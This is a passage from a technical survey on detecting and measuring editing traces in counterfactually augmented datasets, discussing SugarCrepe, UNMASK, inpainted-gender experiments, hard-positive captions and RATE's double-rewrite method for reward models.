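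Whether a significant word is a flaw depends on the classifier's purpose. Gardner and colleagues count every link between a single word and the label as spurious, even that between "amazing" and a positive review, because they want to test understanding of whole sentences. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews may be happy for a classifier to use "amazing". The builder therefore has to read the list of significant words and decide which belong to the target concept.

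### How editing changes a word's link to the label

The same statistic can show whether editing has weakened the links in the original data. Gardner and colleagues define a word's edit sensitivity, *s*, as the probability that the label changed during editing, given that the word appears in the edited text. Let *π* be the share of those texts whose label was positive before the edit. If positive and negative labels are equally likely to flip, the share that is positive afterwards is *π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)*s*. Its distance from one half is

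(1 − 2*s*)(*π* − ½).

This is why they advise flipping the label about half the time. The link disappears when *s* is ½, but when *s* is 1 it keeps its full strength and reverses direction.

Their two collections of hand-edited text fit this pattern. At the BoolQ edits' median sensitivity of 0.429, a word with a 65% share should end up at about 52%, which is hard to tell from chance. In the IMDb reviews, where every edit flipped the label, the same word should end up at 35%, as far from one half as before.

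The IMDb result overstates the problem for someone who trains on originals and copies together. Shares of 65% and 35% average to 50% if the word is equally common in both. The builder should therefore run the test on the edited copies alone, to see what the editor contributed, and again on the combined data, to see what a classifier could learn from single words.

The median can also be good even when the editing didn't help some words. Sensitivity in the BoolQ edits averaged 0.348, with a standard deviation of 0.274, so for many words the label seldom changed. The theory also assumes that which words are edited is unrelated to whether the label flips, and Gardner and colleagues concede that human editing can't meet that condition. They suggest using the theory as a guide and monitoring both sensitivity and *z* as edits come in.

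### Scoring both twins with a blind model

Some traces are spread over a whole sentence. An edit may make a caption slightly odd or ungrammatical without repeating any word. To check for this, the builder can score both twins with a model that is not given the information that decides the label, and count how often the correct twin scores higher.

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this check to benchmarks that test whether vision-language models understand how the parts of a scene fit together. The model gets an image and must choose between the true caption and a false one that differs slightly. Earlier benchmarks made the false captions with rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words. Some of these captions were absurd, such as one about grass eating a horse, and others were barely grammatical.

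The researchers used two text-only models. Vera estimates whether a statement is plausible, and the other judges grammar. Neither sees the image, and each model's answer is the caption it scores higher. They compared these models with 17 versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a caption fits an image. On nine of the ten benchmark tasks, a text-only model did better than every version of CLIP. Udandarao and colleagues later obtained similar results with other text-only models, which averaged 79.2% on the benchmark VL-CheckList, compared with 71.6% for CLIP, and 65.4% on VALSE, compared with 64.0%.

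Hsieh and colleagues then built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. When it had to think of a new object or attribute, the researchers raised the sampling temperature to get more varied suggestions.
2. People compared the captions with the images and removed any that were still true. Changing "child" to "girl", for instance, may not make a caption false.
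3. The researchers calculated how far the true caption outscored the false one on plausibility and on grammar, and used the two differences to place each pair on a 100 × 100 grid. For every two squares on opposite sides of the centre, they kept equal numbers of pairs, discarding some at random from the fuller square.

After the third stage, each pair in which the true caption sounds better is balanced by another in which it sounds worse by about the same amount. Choosing the better-sounding caption should therefore pick the true one half the time. On the 7,512 remaining examples, the two blind models scored between 49.2% and 50.0% on every type of change.

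The new benchmark also cast doubt on a training method that is much like counterfactual augmentation. Other researchers had trained CLIP to reject edited captions, and its scores on the older benchmarks had risen sharply. Hsieh and colleagues repeated this training with captions edited by the old rules. The table gives per cent accuracy on each type of test, after ordinary fine-tuning and after training that added false captions of that type.

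| False captions | Old rules, ordinary training | Old rules, added false captions | SugarCrepe, ordinary training | SugarCrepe, added false captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |

The gains on SugarCrepe are about a fifth as large. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit the artifacts of the old rules. Another possible explanation is that the models learned a real skill that applies only to the kinds of change those rules make. This is less plausible for a third type of false caption, made by inserting "no" or "not". Training on these captions raised accuracy on the matching test from 61.2% to 99.5%, but a model could succeed on that test by rejecting any caption that contains a negation.

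Even after a dataset is filtered to balance the scores of two blind models, other blind models can still score well on it. Udandarao and colleagues measured the grammar model used in the filtering at 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two models from the same family at 67.8% and 68.5%. The language model flan-t5-xl reached 79.5%. A blind captioning model fine-tuned on COCO, which supplied the true captions, reached 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP.

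Length explains part of this. Some of SugarCrepe's false captions add an object to the true one, which makes them longer. A language model gives longer texts a lower total probability, so choosing the more probable caption was right 92.0% of the time for added objects. When the researchers divided the log-probability by the number of tokens, accuracy fell to 16.3%, which means that reversing the answers would be right 83.7% of the time. A builder should therefore look for scores far from 50% in either direction, and include length among the blind scores.

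With counterfactual pairs, the builder also has to record which text is the original. If the originals always sound more natural but are half positive and half negative, the blind score distinguishes edited texts from originals without predicting the label.

A more recent audit shows how the choice of statistic can make a trace look small. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini suggest replacements for one object, attribute or relation in each caption. They needed too many false captions to use SugarCrepe's three stages, so they instead measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model (here, GPT-2). They reported the difference between true and false captions as a rank-biserial correlation, *r*, which is 0 if both groups have the same distribution of scores. It was 0.062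 to 0.099 for objects and attributes, and 0.259 to 0.267 for relations. An *r* of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen false caption has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen true one about 63% of the time.

This measure compares all the true captions with all the false ones, ignoring which belong together. Captions differ greatly in perplexity, so if every edit raised it slightly, *r* could be close to zero even though the false caption in every pair had the higher perplexity. Gandhi and colleagues also used only one of the four false captions for each true caption, the one closest to it in perplexity. That makes some sense for their test, in which a model must reject all four, but someone planning to train on the captions needs to know about the other three too. Comparing each edited text with its own original would avoid both problems.

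### Letting a language model propose the patterns

The checks so far require someone to decide what to count or score. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model decides instead. It reads batches of training examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, and writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any example. For instance, the code might check whether the premise and hypothesis share more than half their words.

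In their test on MultiNLI, the researchers gave the model 5,000 examples, and it generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers split the examples in two, looked for patterns linked to a label in one half, and kept those also linked to it in the other. They then removed overlapping patterns and selected the ten with the highest scores.

The next stage needs a trained classifier, so a builder would have to train a trial model first. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. If it does, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls far enough and consistently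 enough, the researchers conclude that it was using the pattern.

The table shows some of the results. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no link between the pattern and the label.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
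| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There" or a form of "to be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For the three on which they differed, RoBERTa's probability shifted by less than three points in all three training runs, so here a clear link in the data had little effect on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same conclusion from the last row, where neither model was found to use the pattern with the strongest link. That evidence is weaker because the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, or about 17 in a balanced sample of 5,000, and removing it lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing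 negation did. There may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

On two sets of film reviews, the method found many words linked to the label, such as "terrible" and "excellent". It could test 5 patterns in one set and 8 in the other, and it confirmed none of them. The average shifts were 0.26 and 0.67 points. This seems reasonable, because a review that loses "terrible" but stays negative still contains other signs of the verdict. These results come from a single training run.

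The method can find patterns that word counts miss. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most closely linked to the label were all insults. The language model's patterns included words for six of the eight groups of people that the dataset's creators had marked as possible sources of bias. But the largest effect, 66.8 points for BERT, came from removing terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are much of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which confirmed patterns are shortcuts.

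The first two stages also work without a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score language models' answers. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, and the researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether this part has no surface cues or only ones their code can't express. Style and topic are hard to write as true-or-false rules, so the method might also miss the distinctive style of a language-model editor.

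The interventions are harder to interpret when the suspected shortcut is an editing trace, because a language model, GPT-4o, makes those edits too. If the classifier's answer changes, the cause could be the removal of the pattern or something GPT-4o added. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, but something else relevant could still have changed.

### Interpreting the results

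Except for UNMASK's interventions, these checks describe the data but do not show how a model will use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about partial-input tests.

Two models trained on the same data can differ in how much they rely on the same cue. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises to change the label, RoBERTa mostly predicted the new label. A simple fastText model, which also received both the premise and the hypothesis, got only 16% of the rewritten examples right. A low score was likely, because the researchers had chosen the examples partly because a simple model of this kind classified them correctly before the rewriting. The result still shows that the cue could mislead a model with access to the premise.

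A trial model can indicate early which behaviour to expect. Giving it the hypothesis alone is a poor test because it has never seen an input without a premise and may react to the missing premise. Some of the evidence from Gardner and colleagues has a similar weakness. They gave trained models single words alone and found that words with high *z* values raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 points in a model trained on SNLI. They warn that models may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

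*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* avoids the problem by swapping in a premise from another random example. The new premise is almost certainly unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change to "neutral". If it keeps its answer, it is probably relying on the hypothesis. The researchers checked 50 such swaps by hand in each of ten datasets, and the correct label changed in at least 92% of them. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became less attentive to the swapped part even as its accuracy on ordinary test data improved, so good test accuracy can't replace this check.

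If no detector finds an editing trace, the builder still doesn't know how weak a trace the detectors could have found. The builder can estimate this by planting a trace of known strength and running the same checks again. For example, they could add a faint pattern to the edited pictures or a particular word to a few per cent of the edited texts. If a detector misses the planted trace, its failure to find a natural one is little evidence that none exists.

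## Testing a trained classifier with edits that leave the label unchanged

To test whether a trained classifier uses a trace, the builder can run natural test examples through the editor without changing the target concept and see whether the classifier's answers change. For a cow classifier, the image generator could repaint a fence post in each test photograph. The cows are still there, so the answers should stay the same. If the training data came from one-way editing that removed cows, and the classifier misses many cows in the repainted photographs that it found in the originals, it is probably using the trace.

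The same test can expose a classifier that combines the trace with the background. On unedited pictures, this classifier predicts "cow" for grass and "no cow" for sand, and repainting the fence post reverses every prediction. But if half the pictures show grass, the total number of "cow" predictions stays the same, so the builder should compare the two predictions for each picture as well as the totals.

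A null edit, in which the editor is told to change nothing, is unlikely to alter the concept. However, it may leave a weaker trace than a real edit, especially if a language model returns the text unchanged. A label-preserving edit leaves a trace more like the one in the training data, but the editor may change something relevant to the label.

### How a null edit affects an ordinary model

Editing can change a model's answers even if the model has never trained on edited pairs. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove an object from each of 500 pictures. As a control, they asked the editor to return each picture with its content unchanged. They then asked Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, whether a sentence followed from the picture, contradicted it or did neither.

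When the model answered before explaining itself, 3.6% of its answers changed after the null edit and 9.4% after an object was removed. When it reasoned before answering, 8.0% and 13.8% changed. The researchers conclude that editing artifacts alone don't explain the effect of removing objects. That seems right, but when the model reasoned first, the null edit changed more than half as many answers as the removal did.

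A builder who finds that 8% of a classifier's answers change after these edits can't tell from that alone whether the edited training data caused the changes. The test needs a comparison model, ideally the same network trained only on the original examples. If the classifier changes its answers much more often than the comparison model does, that is evidence that it learned from the edited data to use traces of editing as a cue.

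### Repainting hands and heads

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, ran this kind of test with such a comparison. They wanted to stop image models from linking gender with the rest of the scene, such as reporting a tie because the photograph shows a man. They selected photographs from COCO, a large captioned collection, whose captions mention a man or a woman. This gave them 28,487 for training and 13,487 for testing.

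An inpainting model then painted a new person over the largest one in each training photograph. It made 30 versions for each gender, and the researchers kept the one per gender that best matched the caption and the original's objects and colours. They built two training sets from these. One kept the original photographs and added a copy of each with a person of the other gender. The other replaced each original with two inpainted copies, one with a man and one with a woman. In both sets, every scene appears equally often with a man and with a woman.

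The trace can predict gender in the first set. The test photographs show 2.3 men for every woman. If the training photographs have the same ratio, about 70% of the originals show men and about 70% of the added copies show women. A model could then predict gender correctly about 70% of the time using only whether a picture was inpainted. Editing in both directions doesn't prevent this, because the originals are unbalanced. The theorem on mixing real and synthetic pictures implies that combining the trace with the scene would be more accurate still. In the second set every picture is inpainted, so the trace can predict gender only if it differs between men and women.

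To test the trained models, Hirota and colleagues repainted one random body part, such as a hand or the head, in each test photograph. They used the original caption as the prompt, so the edit should not change the person's gender. The table gives how many men each model predicted for every woman, before and after the edit. ResNet-50 and Swin-T are image classifiers, and ClipCap and BLIP-2 write captions.

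| Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ClipCap | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Originals plus inpainted copies | 3.7 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 2.3 → 1.8 |
| Inpainted copies only | 1.9 → 1.8 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

With the mixed training set, the ratio fell by 59% for ResNet-50 and 81% for Swin-T. If each picture counts as either a man or a woman, the share of men that Swin-T predicted fell from 76% to 38%. At least 38% of its answers must therefore have changed from "man" to "woman" because of a repainted hand or head. We would expect this shift if the model had learned that inpainted people are usually women.

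The classifiers trained on originals alone also shifted, by 14% and 16%. Perhaps a new head sometimes made a man look more like a woman. But the share classified as men fell by only about three points for each classifier, from 78% to 75% for ResNet-50 and from 76% to 72% for Swin-T (the Swin-T drop looks larger because of rounding). An effect that small can't explain a drop of nearly 40 points. The captioning models trained on originals moved slightly the other way. The models trained only on inpainted pictures shifted by about 5%, less than most of the models trained on originals.

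BLIP-2 was much less affected than the others, with its predicted share of men falling from 70% to 64%. But the published ratios may understate the effect, because answers that change from "man" to "woman" cancel out those that change the other way.

The test doesn't show where in the picture the models found the trace. Nebioglu and colleagues showed that inpainting often alters the whole picture, so the trace could have been in the repainted hand or in the sky behind it. Repeating the test with the original pixels restored outside the repainted area would help to show which.

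### Why the usual scores missed it

Hirota and colleagues also measured bias on natural test photographs. They covered the people and counted how often each model still predicted a man or a woman. The table gives the ratio of the more common answer to the less common one, which would be 1 for an unbiased model. They also measured leakage, which is how much more a model's output reveals about the person's gender than the correct answers do. An unbiased model would score 0. The output is a list of objects for the classifiers and a caption for the captioning models.

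| Model and measure | Originals only | Originals plus copies | Copies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, people covered | 6.3 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, leakage | 13.4 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Swin-T, people covered | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Swin-T, leakage | 14.3 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| ClipCap, people covered | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| ClipCap, leakage | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| BLIP-2, people covered | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
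| BLIP-2, leakage | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Training ResNet-50 on the originals plus inpainted copies reduced leakage almost as much as training on the copies alone. It also gave the highest object-recognition score of the three training sets (66.9, against 66.4 with originals alone and 66.0 with copies alone). A builder could easily have stopped testing at this point, even though none of these tests contained an inpainted picture and so none measured how the model treats one.

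The inpainting trace may explain why the results with people covered are less encouraging. A model that recognises inpainting can keep its bias on natural photographs, because men still outnumber women among the originals and still appear in their usual surroundings. The difference between the two training sets was smaller on OpenImages, another photograph collection, where ResNet-50's ratio fell from 5.2 to 1.9 with added copies and to 1.1 with copies alone.

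Choosing the best of 30 versions didn't prevent the problem either. People judged the objects near the person similar to those in the original in 57% of the selected pictures, compared with 9% when the researchers chose versions at random, but the models still used traces of the inpainting. An existing object detector scored about the same on real and inpainted pictures (32.0 and 32.3). However, its training had not rewarded using those traces, so its scores are little evidence of how a model trained on the mixture would behave.

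### Captions reworded without changing their meaning

Training on edited captions may cause a similar problem. Several research groups have fine-tuned CLIP to reject captions that a small edit has made wrong, so every edited caption in this training is wrong. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resulting models also give lower scores to edited captions that are still correct.

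Each of their 56,191 test items has an image and three captions. One is the original, one has a change that makes it wrong, and one has a change that keeps its meaning. The wrong captions come from existing benchmarks, and the researchers added the reworded ones, for a total of 112,382 changed captions. There are two kinds of change:

- Replacement, in 27,443 items. "Cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan" in the wrong caption and "cutting board near pan" in the reworded one. The researchers chose the synonyms by hand for common words.
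- Swapping, in 28,748 items. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door" in the wrong caption and "the open door and the crouched cat" in the reworded one.

Let *s*(*c*) be the model's score for the original caption, *s*(*c*ₙ) its score for the wrong one and *s*(*c*ₚ) its score for the reworded one. The usual test requires only that *s*(*c*) > *s*(*c*ₙ), which a random scorer passes half the time. The stricter test also requires that *s*(*c*ₚ) > *s*(*c*ₙ). A random scorer meets both conditions a third of the time. Brittleness is how often the wrong caption's score falls between those of the two correct captions, which also happens a third of the time with random scoring. On samples of 100 items, people passed the stricter test 97% of the time for replacements and 100% for swaps.

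The next table shows results for replacements, in per cent. The "share kept" column is the stricter score divided by the usual one, or how often a model that got the usual test right also ranked the reworded caption correctly. SVLC was trained on wrong captions made by rules and language models. The two DAC models were trained on the same kind of wrong captions plus extra correct descriptions of each picture.

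| Model | Usual test | Stricter test | Share kept | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 76 | 23.2 |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7 | 53.9 | 73 | 23.9 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 58 | 39.9 |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9 | 55.9 | 64 | 32.5 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 56 | 40.1 |

DAC-LLM scored 26 points higher than plain CLIP on the usual test but only two points higher on the stricter one. Its score dropped by 38.7 points between the tests, the largest drop of any model. The paper's abstract compares this with a drop of 12.9 points for plain CLIP, but that figure averages CLIP's drops on replacements (14.9) and swaps (10.9). DAC-LLM's 38.7 covers only replacements, so it should be compared with 14.9.

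A model that passes the usual test more often can also drop further. CREPE-Replace dropped by 19.8 points, five more than CLIP, but kept almost the same share of its correct answers as CLIP did. The damage is therefore clear for SVLC and the DAC models but doubtful for some of the others. Across the seven fine-tuned models from earlier work and both kinds of change, brittleness was higher than plain CLIP's in 10 of 14 cases.

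### Detecting a change, or judging what it means

Kamath and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models learned to detect changes instead of understanding them. Every changed caption in training was wrong, so a model could do well by giving low scores to captions that looked changed. DAC-LLM's average scores on the replacement items fit this account: 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for wrong ones and 0.131 for reworded ones. Its average score therefore dropped slightly more for a harmless synonym than for a real error. Plain CLIP's averages, in the same order, were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229.

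But a model like CLIP scores each caption separately, without comparing it to the original, so it can't apply the rule "any change is wrong" directly. To mark down a changed caption, it needs a trace of the edit in the caption itself. Unusual wording could be such a trace. About four-fifths of the replaced attributes are colours, with "ivory" for "white", "ebony" for "black" and "chestnut" for "brown", and few people would describe a photograph as showing "chestnut grass".

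The model may also have learned too strict a standard for meaning. After training on many captions with the wrong colour, it might score "ivory" as a worse match for a white toilet than "white". That would be a mistake about the target concept and would not involve an editing trace.

The swapped captions help a little in choosing between these explanations. Each reworded caption contains the same words as the original and reads just as naturally, so it shows little sign of editing. NegCLIP and CREPE-Swap, the two models trained on reordered captions, kept 80% of their correct answers, compared with 82% for plain CLIP. If they had learned to penalise every change, the gap should have been larger. The result fits the idea that a model needs a visible sign of editing before it penalises a caption. It also fits the idea that the models are too strict about individual words, because no words changed.

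Kamath and colleagues' figures give little support to their further claim that sensitivity to one kind of change carries over to the other. Models trained on replacements had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, compared with 21.7% for plain CLIP. Models trained on swaps averaged 20.7% on replacements, lower than plain CLIP's 23.2%.

Some of the replacements were made in both directions, which could provide a better test. The researchers changed "near" to "next to" in some captions and "next to" to "near" in others, and did the same with "large" and "big". If one of the words itself lowers a model's score, the score should fall when that word is added and rise when it is removed. If the model is instead too sensitive to small differences in meaning, its score should fall in both directions, provided the original writer chose the better word. The published results combine many words,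 so they don't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also chose the synonyms for the reworded captions themselves, whereas rules and language models wrote the wrong captions used in training. The test can therefore reveal a reaction to odd wording in general, but it could miss a reaction to phrases that a particular editor uses often. The editor that made the training pairs should also write the reworded test captions.

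### Training on both kinds of edit

If models learn that every change makes a caption wrong, one remedy is to train them on changes that keep the caption correct. Kamath and colleagues used Llama-2 70B to reword COCO captions by replacing a word with a synonym or reversing the order of two phrases. They fine-tuned CLIP on 591,753 original captions, each with one wrong version and one reworded version, for a total of 1,775,259 captions. For comparison, they trained another model on only the originals and the wrong versions.

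| Training captions | Replacements: usual / stricter | Swaps: usual / stricter | Brittleness: replacements / swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, no extra training | 61.6 / 46.8 | 60.5 / 49.6 | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| Wrong versions only | 73.9 / 55.7 | 74.3 / 60.5 | 21.0 / 25.1 |
| Wrong and reworded versions | 69.0 / 58.0 | 73.2 / 61.1 | 16.9 / 22.9 |

Reworded captions lowered brittleness on both kinds of change, but raised the stricter score by only 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 for swaps. The model also lost almost five points on the usual test with replacements, and it was still slightly more brittle than plain CLIP on swaps. Average scores on the replacement items were closer to the desired pattern, at 0.232 for original captions, 0.231 for reworded ones and 0.220 for wrong ones.

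The benefit depended on the kind of rewording. A model trained only on swaps, both harmful and harmless, scored 51.6% on the stricter replacement test, while a model trained on both swaps and replacements scored 58.0%. On the stricter swap test, a model trained only on replacements scored 55.6%, while the model trained on both types scored 61.1%. A few harmless edits of one type therefore may not protect against a trace left by another.

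Changing the balance of training had smaller effects as long as the wrong captions kept some weight. With no weight on them, the model learned roughly the opposite, that changes don't matter, and its stricter score on replacements was 49.8%. Giving them a quarter of their normal weight raised this score to 55.5%, and full weight raised it to 58.0%, while brittleness rose only from 15.8% to 16.9%.

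Free paraphrases were less useful than small rewordings. SVLC+Pos was trained on the same wrong captions as SVLC, plus paraphrases of the original captions. It was less brittle than SVLC on replacements (29.8% against 39.9%), but it also did worse on the usual test, so its stricter score hardly changed (45.0% against 44.5%). Kamath and colleagues say that the paraphrases made the model more sensitive to harmless changes. In their results, this is true for swaps but not for replacements. They suggest that paraphrases differ too much from the original captions to teach a model about small changes.

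In the successful version, Llama-2 made the harmless changes to the captions, and an existing automatic procedure made the harmful ones. Llama-2 also tended to correct the original's grammar. A model could therefore still learn to associate Llama-2's wording with right captions and the procedure's wording with wrong ones. The tests wouldn't show this, because neither Llama-2 nor the procedure wrote the reworded captions used in them.

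*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024), a similar test with two correct captions and one wrong one, also found that vision-language models have trouble telling changes in meaning from changes in wording. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training with several correct captions for each image, alongside wrong captions that rearrange the words of a correct one. A model can't use a single unusual word to reject these rearranged captions, but it could still use odd word order.

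### Rewriting a text twice

A builder may want to know how much a classifier responds to the target concept rather than to traces of editing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for measuring this in reward models. To test whether a reward model prefers positive reviews to negative ones, someone could ask a language model to make each negative review positive and then compare the rewards. But the language model will probably also correct spelling mistakes, and the reward model may be responding to those corrections.

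Their solution is to rewrite each text a second time to restore the original attribute. The second rewrite is negative, like the original, but should have the same corrected spelling as the first. Comparing the two rewrites therefore isolates the effect of sentiment.

Let *R*(*y*) be the reward for a text *y*, and let *w* be 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Re(*y*, 1) is a rewrite that adds the attribute, and Re(*y*, 0) is one that removes it. For a text without the attribute, the estimated effect is

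*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

For a text that has it, the estimate is

*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).

Both formulas subtract the reward without the attribute from the reward with it. RATE's overall estimate is the average over all the texts.

Reber and colleagues tested this with whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typing errors to reviews that did. One such review had errors in 30% of its words and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but kept the corrections, and its reward was also −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of 0.

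### When the cancellation works

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. They divide a text's features into the attribute *W*, features *Z* (such as the topic) that rewriting never changes, and features *ξ* (such as spelling) that rewriting may change by accident.

- The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. After any rewrite, *ξ* is a random draw from the same distribution, whether the editor added the attribute or removed it.
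- The accidental changes have a separate effect on the reward. The reward is a sum, *R* = *R*₁(*W*, *Z*) + *R*₂(*ξ*), in which each part may also depend on the prompt. Correcting the spelling must therefore add as much to the reward of a positive review as to that of a negative one.

Theorem 4.1 says that if the rewards are bounded, the texts are independent random samples from a population and both values of the attribute occur, the estimate is unbiased. Its typical error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of texts. The main step of the proof is short. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

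*R*₁(1, *Z*) + E[*R*₂(*ξ*′)] − *R*₁(0, *Z*) − E[*R*₂(*ξ*″)],

where *ξ*′ and *ξ*″ are the accidental features of the two rewrites. They have the same distribution, so their expected rewards cancel, leaving *R*₁(1, *Z*) − *R*₁(0, *Z*). This is the effect of changing the attribute alone.

The first assumption rules out traces that depend on the direction of the edit, such as a phrase the editor uses only when making a review positive. The method would count that phrase's effect as part of the effect of sentiment. The assumption also requires the first rewrite to make all the accidental changes. If the editor makes a text more formal each time, the second rewrite will be more formal than the first, and the difference won't cancel. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, intended to show that the method can work.

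### Experiments with reward models

As the researchers added more typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel, both a simple comparison of average rewards and a single-rewrite comparison increasingly suggested that starting with a vowel lowers the reward, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They then used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length. They varied the link between length and positive sentiment from none to perfect by choosing different mixtures of reviews. The simple comparison changed greatly with the mixture, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness, which was presumably positive. The double-rewrite estimate stayed almost constant as they strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity.

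The choice of method also affected the estimates for reward models in actual use. Comparing average rewards gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller estimates of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be largely a product of comparing averages. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct such biases in an earlier model. Double rewriting indicated that it had reduced the effect of length less than the comparison of averages suggested, and that it may also have begun to penalise complexity.

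Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used pairs of this kind to test for five habits of language models, including vagueness and jargon. GPT-4o first exaggerated the habit in an answer, then rewrote that version to remove it, and the models being tested compared the two rewrites. People also judged 100 pairs for each habit. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. The reward models often preferred answers formatted as lists, but so did people, so a model's response to a feature is not necessarily a fault.

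### Comparing the original with its double rewrite

RATE removes the effect of the trace, but the same texts can also measure it. The original and its double rewrite should have the same attribute, so any difference in their rewards should come from the accidental changes. For the review with typing errors, that difference is −5.6 − (−7.6) = 2.0, which is the entire false effect of the single rewrite.

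Reber and colleagues compare the rewards of originals and double rewrites to check whether the rewriter changes more than it should. For chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment, the two sets of rewards had visibly different distributions. The same comparison might show whether a trained classifier relies on an editing trace, but this is an inference from their work, and they report no such test. The builder would edit each natural test example to the opposite label and back again, then count how often the classifier's answer differs from its answer to the original. As before, the builder would need to compare this count with that of a classifier trained only on originals.

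This approach has an advantage over a null edit because the editor must make substantive changes twice, which should leave the kind of trace found in the training pairs. It is also affordable for text, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

This test can miss a trace that depends on the direction of the edit. Suppose the training data used two-way editing, and inserting a cow left a different mark from removing one. If the builder removes a cow from a test picture and puts one back, the picture has the insertion mark. That mark went with "cow" in training, so a classifier that uses it will still give the correct answer and seem stable. The builder can also check whether the classifier finds cows more reliably after the double edit than in the untouched photographs. If it does, it may be using the mark.

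The second edit may also fail to restore the original label. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot answer called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, although the data labeled its sentiment as negative. After one rewrite to make the sentiment positive and a second to make it negative, the answer called the soup a "disappointing example", and the reward had fallen from 0.100 to 0.051. The reward model may have been responding to the change in meaning.

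Other examples are harder to interpret. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. After the double rewrite, all four of the short answers earned a higher reward, by 0.014 to 0.031, while two of the long ones gained and two lost. One short answer began in lower case and came back in tidy sentences, which looks like a trace of the editor. But another, a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives, came back with an explanation added to at least one item, so the second rewrite had not fully undone the first. The builder would have to read a sample of the double rewrites and discard those whose label or content has changed before attributing such differences to a trace.

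## Comparing models trained on pairs from different writers

Running test examples through an editor shows how a finished classifier reacts to that editor. To see how the choice of editor affected training, a builder can train several models on pairs from different editors, keeping the source examples, number of pairs and training settings the same. The builder then tests each model on generated pairs like those in one of the training sets, and on natural examples. If one editor's pairs teach the target concept better, the model trained on them should score highest on both tests. If it scores highest only on the generated pairs, it has probably learned something about how they were written.

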